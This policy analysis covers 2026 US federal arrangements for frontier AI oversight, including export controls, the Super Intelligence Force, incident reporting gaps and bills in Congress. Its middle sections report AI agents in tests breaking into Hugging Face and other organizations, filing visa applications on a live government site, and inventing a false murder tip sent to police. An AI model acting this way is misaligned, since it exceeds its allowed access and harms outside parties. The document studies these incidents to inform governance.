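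Treasury's lead on the clearinghouse is also unusual. Mondaq (2026), a legal analysis, says this suggests the financial industry will have a key role, and notes that several bodies already share information about cyber threats. CISA had been collecting reports of exploited flaws and telling others to fix them since 2021. Bessent's interest and the loss of a third of CISA's staff probably explain why Trump chose Treasury. But a bank or utility that finds a serious flaw now has one more federal office to consider.

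Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the idea that it was voluntary a fiction, because officials could use such an open-ended order to gain control over companies. Another concern, raised on Mondaq, was that the risk of national security scrutiny might leave developers with little real choice.

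Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and kept the division of security duties that Congress made in 2014. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, it also called on the FBI, the intelligence director's office and ONCD to maintain "deep, proactive" partnerships with the AI industry. Developers that already dealt with CAISI, the NSA, CISA and Treasury thus had more agencies seeking close relationships with them.

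### Commerce uses an older power

Ten days after Trump ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from offering two models to foreigners. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on June 9. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that Anthropic had tested the model with the government and received approval to release it. On June 12, Commerce sent a letter invoking the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict the spread of emerging technologies.

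The export rule had the practical effect of a recall, because Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The company presumably had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of Commerce's export controls, later defended the decision to members of Congress. He said it came from an evaluation of the risks and denied that a phone call had prompted it, according to S&P Global. When the members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also explained that, unlike an ordinary license application, this type of letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export license, does not require formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

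Commerce could therefore act within days, which would be valuable if a model were dangerous. But the strongest power the government has used over a frontier model belongs to a bureau that does not test models and need not ask the departments that understand weapons. Under the order, the NSA judges models, developers take part voluntarily and nobody can require a license. None of this limited Commerce, because its power came from a law and another clause of the order left every department's legal authority unchanged.

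If the account of the earlier approval is right, one part of the government cleared Fable 5 and another stopped it three days after release. The source of that account had an interest in giving it, and new evidence may have emerged between the two decisions. But developers now had a reason to doubt that taking part in voluntary testing would protect them. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) raised the wider concern that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to depend on American AI.

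### A framework that the public cannot read

*White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that White House cyber officials had finished an outline of the voluntary framework by August 3, close to the 60-day deadline, and invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review it. The White House decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. That fear is reasonable because the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and a company with early access to a powerful model could fix its flaws or build products before its competitors.

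Secrecy also made the framework hard to use. By September even the companies that had commented on a draft were essentially working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios also reported that the framework gave companies no process for publicly reporting when a model caused harm before its release. That omission mattered because in July, during a test, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps.) The summer's incidents involved models that developers were still testing, but the framework dealt with what a model might enable hackers to do after release.

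### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents. Researchers use the term for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, so the new name does not mean anyone has built one, and it changes no existing law. Several AI companies also signed an accord at the White House with safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding" but that nobody can enforce in court.

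On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton had been chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) names three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law
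- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring

The list may be incomplete, but it has nobody from Treasury, Commerce or CISA, the agencies that run the clearinghouse, issued the export letter and protect civilian networks. Those agencies would have to carry out much of what the group recommends. They are not shut out, though, because Clayton has since worked closely with Treasury, the NSA, ONCD and other White House offices, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

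The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, who was Susie Wiles when Clayton took the job and is now Stephen Miller. Trump gave the Force 120 days to send him recommendations, so they are due on February 1, 2027. The Force is a coordinating body that the president can change or end as he likes, and Clayton has not announced any power to give orders to departments or companies.

An intelligence director is an odd choice for this work. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The intelligence agencies know a great deal about foreign hackers and China's AI companies, and Clayton's years at the Securities and Exchange Commission gave him experience of making companies disclose bad news. But Trump also told the Force to consult consumers, religious groups and public interest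 organizations, and some of them may be reluctant to confide in the head of the spy agencies.

### New units at Justice and the Pentagon

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force by a memo dated October 13 and announced it on November 5, according to the National Law Review (2026). Two senior officials lead it, the associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general, with members from the FBI, the National Security Division and other parts of the department. The memo gives it six jobs:

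- organize the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI
- keep prosecutors from working on the same case without knowing it
- recommend enforcement priorities
- act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group
- take over an earlier AI task force, which the attorney general announced in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws
- write guidance on prosecutions and on companies' compliance, and advise on legislation

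When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case, but they do not appear to need its approval. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect notification to slow investigations and give defense lawyers another office to appeal to. These drawbacks seem acceptable if notification prevents two conflicting prosecutions of one company, but not if senior officials use it to discourage awkward cases. Both are possible, because the task force is supposed to enforce the law and also to support AI innovation.

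The Pentagon's change was mostly a new name. Its Chief Digital and AI Office, which supplies AI tools to the armed forces, became the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, the official in charge, said its programs would continue uninterrupted. But the public could learn less about who ran them. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's website now listed only two leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and intelligence. An unnamed source told Vincent that several senior jobs were empty. Some confusion is normal in a reorganization, but companies, Congress and soldiers need to know who is responsible for software that helps plan military operations.

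### Clayton's three posts

Clayton became acting National Cyber Director on November 23, while Kirsten Davies waited for Senate confirmation. He now leads the intelligence community, the White House's AI work and ONCD. Formally, he is closer than anyone before him to being in charge of the government's response to AI-enabled hacking.

Having one person as both cyber director and AI lead avoids turf disputes between the two posts and makes it clear whom companies should call. Clayton has already worked on AI policy for a few months, and ONCD has no other confirmed leader. But he has three demanding jobs, two of them temporary. When the Senate confirms Davies, Clayton will lose the cyber post, and two people will have to start the work of joining the offices again.

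Combining the two posts also removes a check. Under the June order, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director before deciding whether a model is covered. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it is also one of the intelligence agencies that Clayton oversees. An adviser from outside the intelligence community might ask whether the NSA is being too secretive or giving too much weight to its own interest in hacking tools. As long as Clayton holds both posts, the NSA director will be consulting someone responsible for the NSA's intelligence work, which leaves little of the redundancy that Martin Landau valued.

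### Twenty visa applications

On October 9, 2026, the State Department disclosed that an Anthropic model had filed 20 applications for temporary US visas on the department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion piece, puts the 19 in August 2025, but MeriTalk (2026), relying on The New York Times, dates all 20 between May and August 2026. The forms were incomplete and nobody processed them. The department said its systems were never compromised.

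Anthropic tests its models on both simulated and real websites, often by asking them to fill in forms. It reported that one model, unable to get a practice version of a government form to work, found the real site and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not say which agency ran that site, so it is unclear whether this is how the visa applications happened. It found such cases in a review of its test records that began in July, after models had broken into other companies' systems.

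| Who | How they learned | What they did | Under what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review of test records | Told the White House and the affected agencies, published a report, and cut off live internet access in all internal tests | Control of its own tests |
| State Department | Anthropic told it on October 8 | Confirmed the incident to the public | Control of its own website |
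| Super Intelligence Force | Anthropic | Told all AI companies to report incidents immediately, repair the harm and prevent a repeat | None that it named |

The Force said on October 9 that notification and repair were "not optional", and some news outlets wrote that reporting had become mandatory. But the statement set no penalty, and eight days later Clayton said the Force was still considering mandatory reporting. He said on television that his group had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and fix their systems. By then Anthropic had already taken the main steps of stopping the activity and notifying the agencies, though Clayton's intervention may have made it take the repairs more seriously.

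Other agencies had related powers that did not quite cover the case. CISA's directives do not bind AI companies, and its pending incident reporting rule covers attacks on infrastructure companies, not harm that a company's products do to others. The NSA's tests measure hacking ability, which filling in a public form does not require. The Justice Department can prosecute computer fraud, and Trump had told it to give AI cases priority. The Force itself referred to unauthorized and fraudulent use of government systems. But the main computer crime law punishes people who intentionally break in, and a company whose test went wrong could argue that nobody intended a break-in.

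The same disclosure covered a false murder tip. In a test on July 18, a Claude model invented a witness account and sent it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it. Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian account of Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so a threshold based on advanced hacking ability would almost certainly not have covered the model.

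The voluntary system arguably worked, but it depended on Anthropic choosing to look for the problem. The harm was slight, and the company admitted the problem and changed its tests. TGCOM24's *Anthropic*, an Italian summary of The Washington Post's reporting, notes that the company did not say how many incidents it had found. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected agencies at their request, so part of the government also preferred silence. OpenAI has disclosed unplanned contacts between its agents and the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Transluce, an outside laboratory, detected a failed attack on the Education Department's site by agents that it suspected were OpenAI's. Other incidents may remain undetected because nobody has looked for them.

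### Duties that nobody holds

By December 1, 2026, several jobs that the year's events had shown to be necessary still belonged to no federal office.

- **Collecting incident reports.** No federal law requires an AI developer to tell anyone when its model damages or misuses someone else's system. California has required large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state since January 2026, but incomplete visa forms would probably not qualify.
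- **Checking a developer's account.** After Claude models broke into three organizations during tests, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate that claim without the logs, which the company had withheld. The Cyber Safety Review Board, had it still existed, might have studied such a case, but it could not have demanded the logs either.
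- **Stopping a dangerous model from being used inside the United States.** Commerce can restrict exports. Its letter took Anthropic's models away from Americans only because Anthropic switched them off for everyone, and a developer that could verify its users' nationality might not have to.
- **Testing for dangers other than hacking.** The June order's tests cover cyber abilities only. CAISI can look at whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but only if the developer agrees, and the White House pandemic office has too few people to do much with the results.
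- **Watching models before release.** Developers can bring in the government when they think a model may be covered, but nobody has a duty to inspect the tests that companies run on their own premises, where this year's incidents began.
- **Choosing who gets early access.** The government helps developers select trusted partners, but no agency has to publish the criteria, explain a refusal or hear an appeal.
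- **Settling disagreements between agencies.** If the NSA clears a model that Commerce wants to stop, only the president can decide between them. Clayton can bring the two sides together, but he cannot overrule the commerce secretary.

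## How far the cyber and biodefense record applies to AI

The missing AI duties resemble gaps that presidents and Congress spent more than twenty years trying to close in cybersecurity and biodefense. The lessons for AI from those attempts depend on how alike the three problems are. The table compares them on seven features as of December 1, 2026.

| Feature | Cybersecurity | Biodefense | Frontier AI |
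|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies involved | About 100 civilian agencies protect their own networks, and each industry has a lead agency | 15 departments and 9 independent agencies | About a dozen departments and White House offices in the June 2026 order alone |
| Who owns the systems at risk | Mostly private companies, plus the agencies themselves | Hospitals, farms, laboratories and states | A few developers own the models, but the damage can fall on anyone's systems |
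| Where the expertise is | NSA, FBI, CISA and security companies | Mostly HHS, with the Agriculture Department, Army laboratories and universities | Mostly the developers, with small teams at CAISI and the NSA |
| Power to compel private firms | Some industry regulators have it, but CISA does not, apart from a reporting rule that is not final | The Food and Drug Administration controls which drugs and tests firms may sell, and states regulate most farms | Commerce can restrict exports, but nobody can stop use inside the country |
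| Speed of change | Attackers use half of the flaws they exploit within two days of disclosure | An outbreak spreads in weeks, but the list of likely threats changes over years | New models arrive every few months |
| Same office promotes and oversees the industry | Rarely | In part, since HHS pays for research and products that it also regulates | Often, including the Super Intelligence Force |
| Visible and frequent failures | Frequent, but victims often hide them | Rare and hard to miss, though the cause may be unclear | Frequent in 2026, but known mainly because developers disclosed them |

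The three problems are most alike in the number of agencies involved, but the agencies divide the work differently. In cybersecurity, every agency has computers to protect, so a central office has to change the habits of a hundred organizations. In AI, as in biodefense, a smaller group with different expertise has to agree on questions such as whether a model is too dangerous to release or whether an outbreak is natural. The problems also overlap, since the Atlantic Council warns that people could use AI to design entirely new pathogens, and the June order was mainly about hacking. Any AI office would therefore rely on the cyber and biodefense offices, which lost much of their staff in 2025.

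AI differs most from cybersecurity and biodefense in where the expertise is. The government already had skilled hackers at the NSA and disease specialists at HHS, and needed to get their knowledge to other agencies. With AI, the developers know far more about their models than any agency does. Congress gave CAISI at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Reorganization can only move experts the government already has, so an AI office could coordinate every agency perfectly and still know only what developers told it.

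In terms of government power over companies, AI is closest to cybersecurity, where the responsible agency mostly gives advice and other agencies hold the legal powers. AI changes faster than the rules for cybersecurity or biodefense allow for. By the time the White House had outlined its voluntary framework, the July break-in at Hugging Face had exposed a risk that the framework did not cover. CISA's list of exploited flaws may be a better model for AI than a fixed rule, because CISA can add to the list without rewriting the directive behind it.

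Trump told the Super Intelligence Force both to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans. Clayton sees no conflict between these aims. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would make other risks easier to manage, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). This may be true of competition with China, but when a safety test would delay an American model by a month, somebody has to choose between the two aims. Congress faced a similar conflict over nuclear power and in 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors. CISA had less of this problem because nobody expected it to help software companies sell their products.

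Small failures in AI are now frequent enough for officials to learn from, as they are in cybersecurity. The catastrophes that worry people most would be rare, as in biodefense. An AI office would need to handle routine incidents and, unlike the pandemic office, keep its staff through quiet years.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

A few companies develop frontier AI, while CISA's proposed reporting rule alone would cover hundreds of thousands of organizations. Much of the cyber record concerns getting many organizations to do routine work, which is not the main difficulty with AI. A cabinet secretary could reach every leading AI developer with a few phone calls, so a central office may seem unnecessary.

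But companies that are easy to find are not necessarily easy to control. Trump withdrew the first version of the June order after two technology executives and a former czar lobbied him. Because there are so few companies, they also notice fragmentation more, as CAISI, the NSA, Treasury, Commerce and the FBI all approach them. This concentration may not last. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its internal settings, and run it without the developer's help. In its client advice *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to look harder at companies that host Chinese open-weight models.

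The cyber and biodefense record may also apply less well to AI because AI has no older regulator to merge or promote. Congress built both CISA and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from units that already had staff and money. CAISI is tiny by comparison, so a new AI agency would probably take longer to become useful than CISA did. But creating one would not require moving functions out of a department that needs them, as Congress did with the medicine stockpile.

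The most serious reason to doubt that the cyber and biodefense record applies to AI is that people disagree about what the government should be trying to achieve with AI. Trump wants the industry to grow, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to stop its most advanced work, and others care mainly about jobs, electricity bills or children. Almost nobody wants hospitals to lose their records or an epidemic to spread, so the arguments in cybersecurity and biodefense were mostly about who should do the work and at what cost. A coordinator can help agencies pursue a common goal but cannot settle what that goal should be.

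Cybersecurity and biodefense also had some disputes of this kind, such as whether the NSA should watch civilian networks and whether CISA should answer false claims about elections. Some narrower aims for AI have wide support, such as keeping AI agents from breaking into other people's computers. Members of both parties have also sponsored bills to make developers report incidents. The record is therefore a better guide to tasks such as testing models and responding to incidents than to how fast AI should advance.

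### A coordinator over the existing agencies

The administration has proposed keeping its current arrangement. In March 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks, then his AI czar, published a four-page framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws and rely on existing agencies for oversight, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). Kratsios defended this approach again in September, when Trump announced plans for what became the Super Intelligence Force. He said AI regulation should be "use case and sector specific" and noted that different agencies already oversee drone delivery, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnostics, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump to Launch 'AI Force,' Name AI 'Czar'*. Under the administration's proposal, someone at the White House would connect these agencies.

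Leaving AI to existing industry regulators resembles Bill Clinton's 1998 arrangement, with Richard Clarke as coordinator. It suits AI products well, because the Food and Drug Administration knows much more about medical devices than a general AI regulator would. But a model that breaks into another company's servers during training has no use case yet, so no industry regulator is responsible for it.

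MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but objected that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have". Clayton has more weight than Clarke had, since he runs the intelligence community and the Senate has confirmed him for that job. Trump says he modeled the Force on the Space Force, but Congress created the Space Force by law as a branch of the military with its own troops and budget, while no law establishes Clayton's group.

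### An AI director created by law

Sacks's term ended in late March 2026, days after the framework appeared, and Clayton did not take over as czar until October. Mythos, the withdrawn order, the Commerce letter to Anthropic and the break-in at Hugging Face all came during that gap. The gap is the best argument for a permanent post of AI director, like that of the National Cyber Director.

The idea has less support in Congress than one might expect. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, includes no bill for such a post in its list of measures on frontier models and cybersecurity. Two bills address parts of the same problem. Representative Jen Kiggans, a Virginia Republican, introduced the AI for America Act to create a unified federal AI strategy, ExecutiveGov reported. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California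 Democrat, provides for a council of the agencies' chief AI officers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Neither had become law by December.

The defense act in which Congress created the National Cyber Director also set up a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office inside the White House science office, mainly to support the coordination of federal AI research. The office has no power over agencies' safety work, and few people mention it in the current debate, so a new law would have to do more than create another office.

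The obvious objection to creating an AI office by law is that the pandemic office stood empty for a year despite its legal status. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring Senate confirmation, authorizing money for several years and letting the director hire permanent staff, but these steps would not make a president listen to the director. A new director would also share responsibility for AI-enabled hacking with the National Cyber Director, and the White House has already had trouble with two offices that had nearly the same job.

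### A National Cyber Director with "primary responsibility"

Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, would strengthen the existing Office of the National Cyber Director. In his June 2026 article, he proposes that Congress give the director "primary responsibility" within the Executive Office of the President for developing and coordinating cyber strategy and assessing how agencies carry it out, and "lead responsibility" for the response to emerging cyber risks. Congress would also let the office check agencies' rules for contradictions and give it more authority over cyber spending.

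Ma had asked for something similar in October 2025, but through an executive order. She wanted Trump to give the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) the power to convene civilian agencies on cyber policy, review their budgets and lead the work on conflicting regulations. She also wanted the office to lead a rewrite of Barack Obama's 2016 directive on cyber incidents. An order would be quicker than a law, but a later president could withdraw it.

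By December, neither Trump nor Congress had done what Frazier and Ma asked. Instead, the White House was preparing to fold ONCD into a structure under the National Security Council. Trump's budget kept the office at 85 full-time employees but cut its funding by $3 million.

Frazier's model is the US Trade Representative, a White House official who gained power in stages:

1. Through the 1950s the State Department led trade negotiations. Congress thought foreign policy was influencing trade decisions too much, so in 1962 it created a Special Representative for Trade Negotiations in the Executive Office of the President.
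2. In the Trade Act of 1974 Congress gave the office more standing and more legal authority.
3. In 1979 Jimmy Carter expanded its duties and resources through a reorganization plan, which at that time took effect unless Congress objected.
4. By the end of the decade the representative had primary responsibility in law for developing trade policy and coordinating how agencies carried it out. The representative was also the president's principal adviser on trade and the chief US negotiator.

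The growth took seventeen years and continued under presidents of both parties. Congress created ONCD in 2021, so it is still young by that standard, and its current weakness does not prove that it will stay weak. Frazier says only that the trade representative's new mandate "theoretically" led to a more consistent policy, so the case shows that a White House office can accumulate power but not that the results improve.

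The comparison is less encouraging in other ways. Congress could take trade negotiation away from the State Department because one person can negotiate for the whole country, but nobody can take over the daily protection of a hundred agencies' computers in the same way. Congress also had a strong interest of its own in the change, because the Constitution gives it power over foreign trade and it wanted a negotiator who would pay attention to it. Since 1983, a president has needed a vote in Congress to use a reorganization plan like Carter's.

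The words "primary responsibility" would probably change little unless Congress also changed the part of the 2021 law that leaves each department's authority intact. Obama's 2016 directive also named leads, but nobody had to obey them. Power over budgets would matter more, because an agency could then lose money for ignoring a strategy. A stronger director would still cover only the cyber part of AI, and would have had little to do with an invented murder tip or a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

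### A legal basis for CAISI

Putting CAISI into law has the widest support of any of these proposals. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argues that it would be unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Trump's officials kept the testing unit but by November 2026 had renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale.

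The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. It would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, which is at least double what Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. Congress put a similar limit on the pandemic office.

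In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and three colleagues from both parties reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. A committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, but it never became law. Neither bill had passed by December.

The nearest precedent for giving CAISI a legal basis is the 2018 law that created CISA. That agency began with hardly any new powers and grew later, and CAISI could develop similarly. The main objection is that CAISI's tests would remain voluntary, so a developer could refuse to submit a dangerous model. Kratsios supports a legal basis but wants the center to concentrate on standards, which would leave even less room for testing.

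Congress could answer the objection by creating the center and separately requiring developers to cooperate. The center would then have the experts to make use of that cooperation. A law that only added staff would still help, because most other proposals assume that someone in the government can understand a frontier model well enough to judge it.

### One place for incident reports

Several lawmakers want developers to report serious incidents to the federal government. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Cantwell's framework would cover the loss of control over AI agents, dangerous cyber abilities and failures of important safeguards. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for mandatory reports,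 according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The reports could still be split among several offices. The House Science Committee has approved a bill for a voluntary program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses CAISI, to track AI flaws. Treasury already runs the clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. CISA is trying to set up an AI information-sharing center for infrastructure companies. If all of these went ahead, a developer whose agent broke into a bank's network might have to work out which of four offices to tell, which is the confusion that Obama tried to end with his 2016 directive.

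The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents is the obvious precedent for AI, but a discouraging one, because CISA's rule implementing it is still not final. Much of the delay came from the number of organizations and overlapping rules that CISA had to consider. There are far fewer AI developers, so Congress could specify the reporting duty, the deadline and the receiving office in the law itself, which could then take effect without waiting for a long rulemaking.

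Companies may hide problems if they expect regulators to punish them for reporting them. Infrastructure companies grew more guarded in 2025 after DHS removed their legal protection for sharing information. A reporting law would therefore need to limit how agencies could use the reports, although protecting companies completely would make it harder to hold a careless developer responsible. Congress could draw on examples from aviation and cybersecurity, where officials have faced this tradeoff for years.

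### A new agency with licensing powers

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have the most ambitious plan. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public. They envision a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who will join the Senate in January, has proposed an independent AI safety agency.

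Licensing means that a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. Sanders and Casar have not yet worked out in detail how an agency would grant it, and neither has El-Sayed. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that comes close to licensing. It would punish AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems, which assumes that someone has the power to authorize them.

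The Sanders-Casar definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply. Its criteria include being able to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Some existing systems arguably meet at least one of these, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A ban that covered models already in use would have much larger effects than its title suggests.

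DHS is the nearest precedent for a merger on this scale, and CISA's chemical plant program is the nearest precedent for the powers involved. That program's end in 2023 shows that even a working inspection system can disappear if Congress does not renew it. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission objected that building a new cyber agency would delay more urgent work. That objection is stronger for AI, which changes faster.

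The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill partly addresses this problem. Developers usually gain from delay in creating a regulator, but under the bill they could not continue their most advanced work until the agency existed, so they would have a reason to want it soon. However, if Congress could not agree on the agency, the pause could continue indefinitely, which many members would never accept.

Other lawmakers would give emergency powers to existing departments. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Either power would fill the most dangerous gap of 2026 much sooner than a new agency could. But if Congress enacted both, two secretaries of equal rank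 could disagree about the same model.

Commerce would also have to restrain an industry it promotes. An independent agency would avoid that conflict and be harder for a president to influence, though it would have to compete for experts with AI companies that can pay much more.

### What could change in January 2027

Democrats won the House and Senate in November 2026. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not become law by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

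Obernolte still hopes to pass a version of his broader AI bill before that date, which would write CAISI into law and fund it at $100 million a year through 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Congress has little time left, and support is moving away from his version. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without him. Lau and colleagues report that her version would require more incident reports and add disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human help.

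The two also differ over the states. The original bill would bar states for three years from adding certain new obligations for AI developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan now wants federal law to be a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, supports a federal role in catastrophic risks but opposes the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Technology companies want one national standard because they would otherwise face up to fifty sets of rules. There was a similar argument over conflicting cybersecurity regulations, which the National Cyber Director had no power to settle.

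Trump can veto any of these bills. If every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. That much Republican support is unlikely for a new department but possible for a smaller measure inside a bill that most members want to pass, which is how Congress created the National Cyber Director.

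Democrats do not need Trump's signature to hold hearings, issue subpoenas or question nominees. WilmerHale expects them to examine how CAISI's mission has changed, whether staff losses have affected its independence, and how the cuts have affected CISA. They can also write staffing conditions into spending bills, although Trump would have to sign those.

Reform of Congress itself looks less likely. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer has not taken a position. The Solarium Commission proposed combining cyber oversight in one committee per chamber,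 but five years later, in 2025, Ma found that Congress had "no appetite" for it.

House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. They plan to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it will depend on developers to answer its questions, as the executive branch does now.
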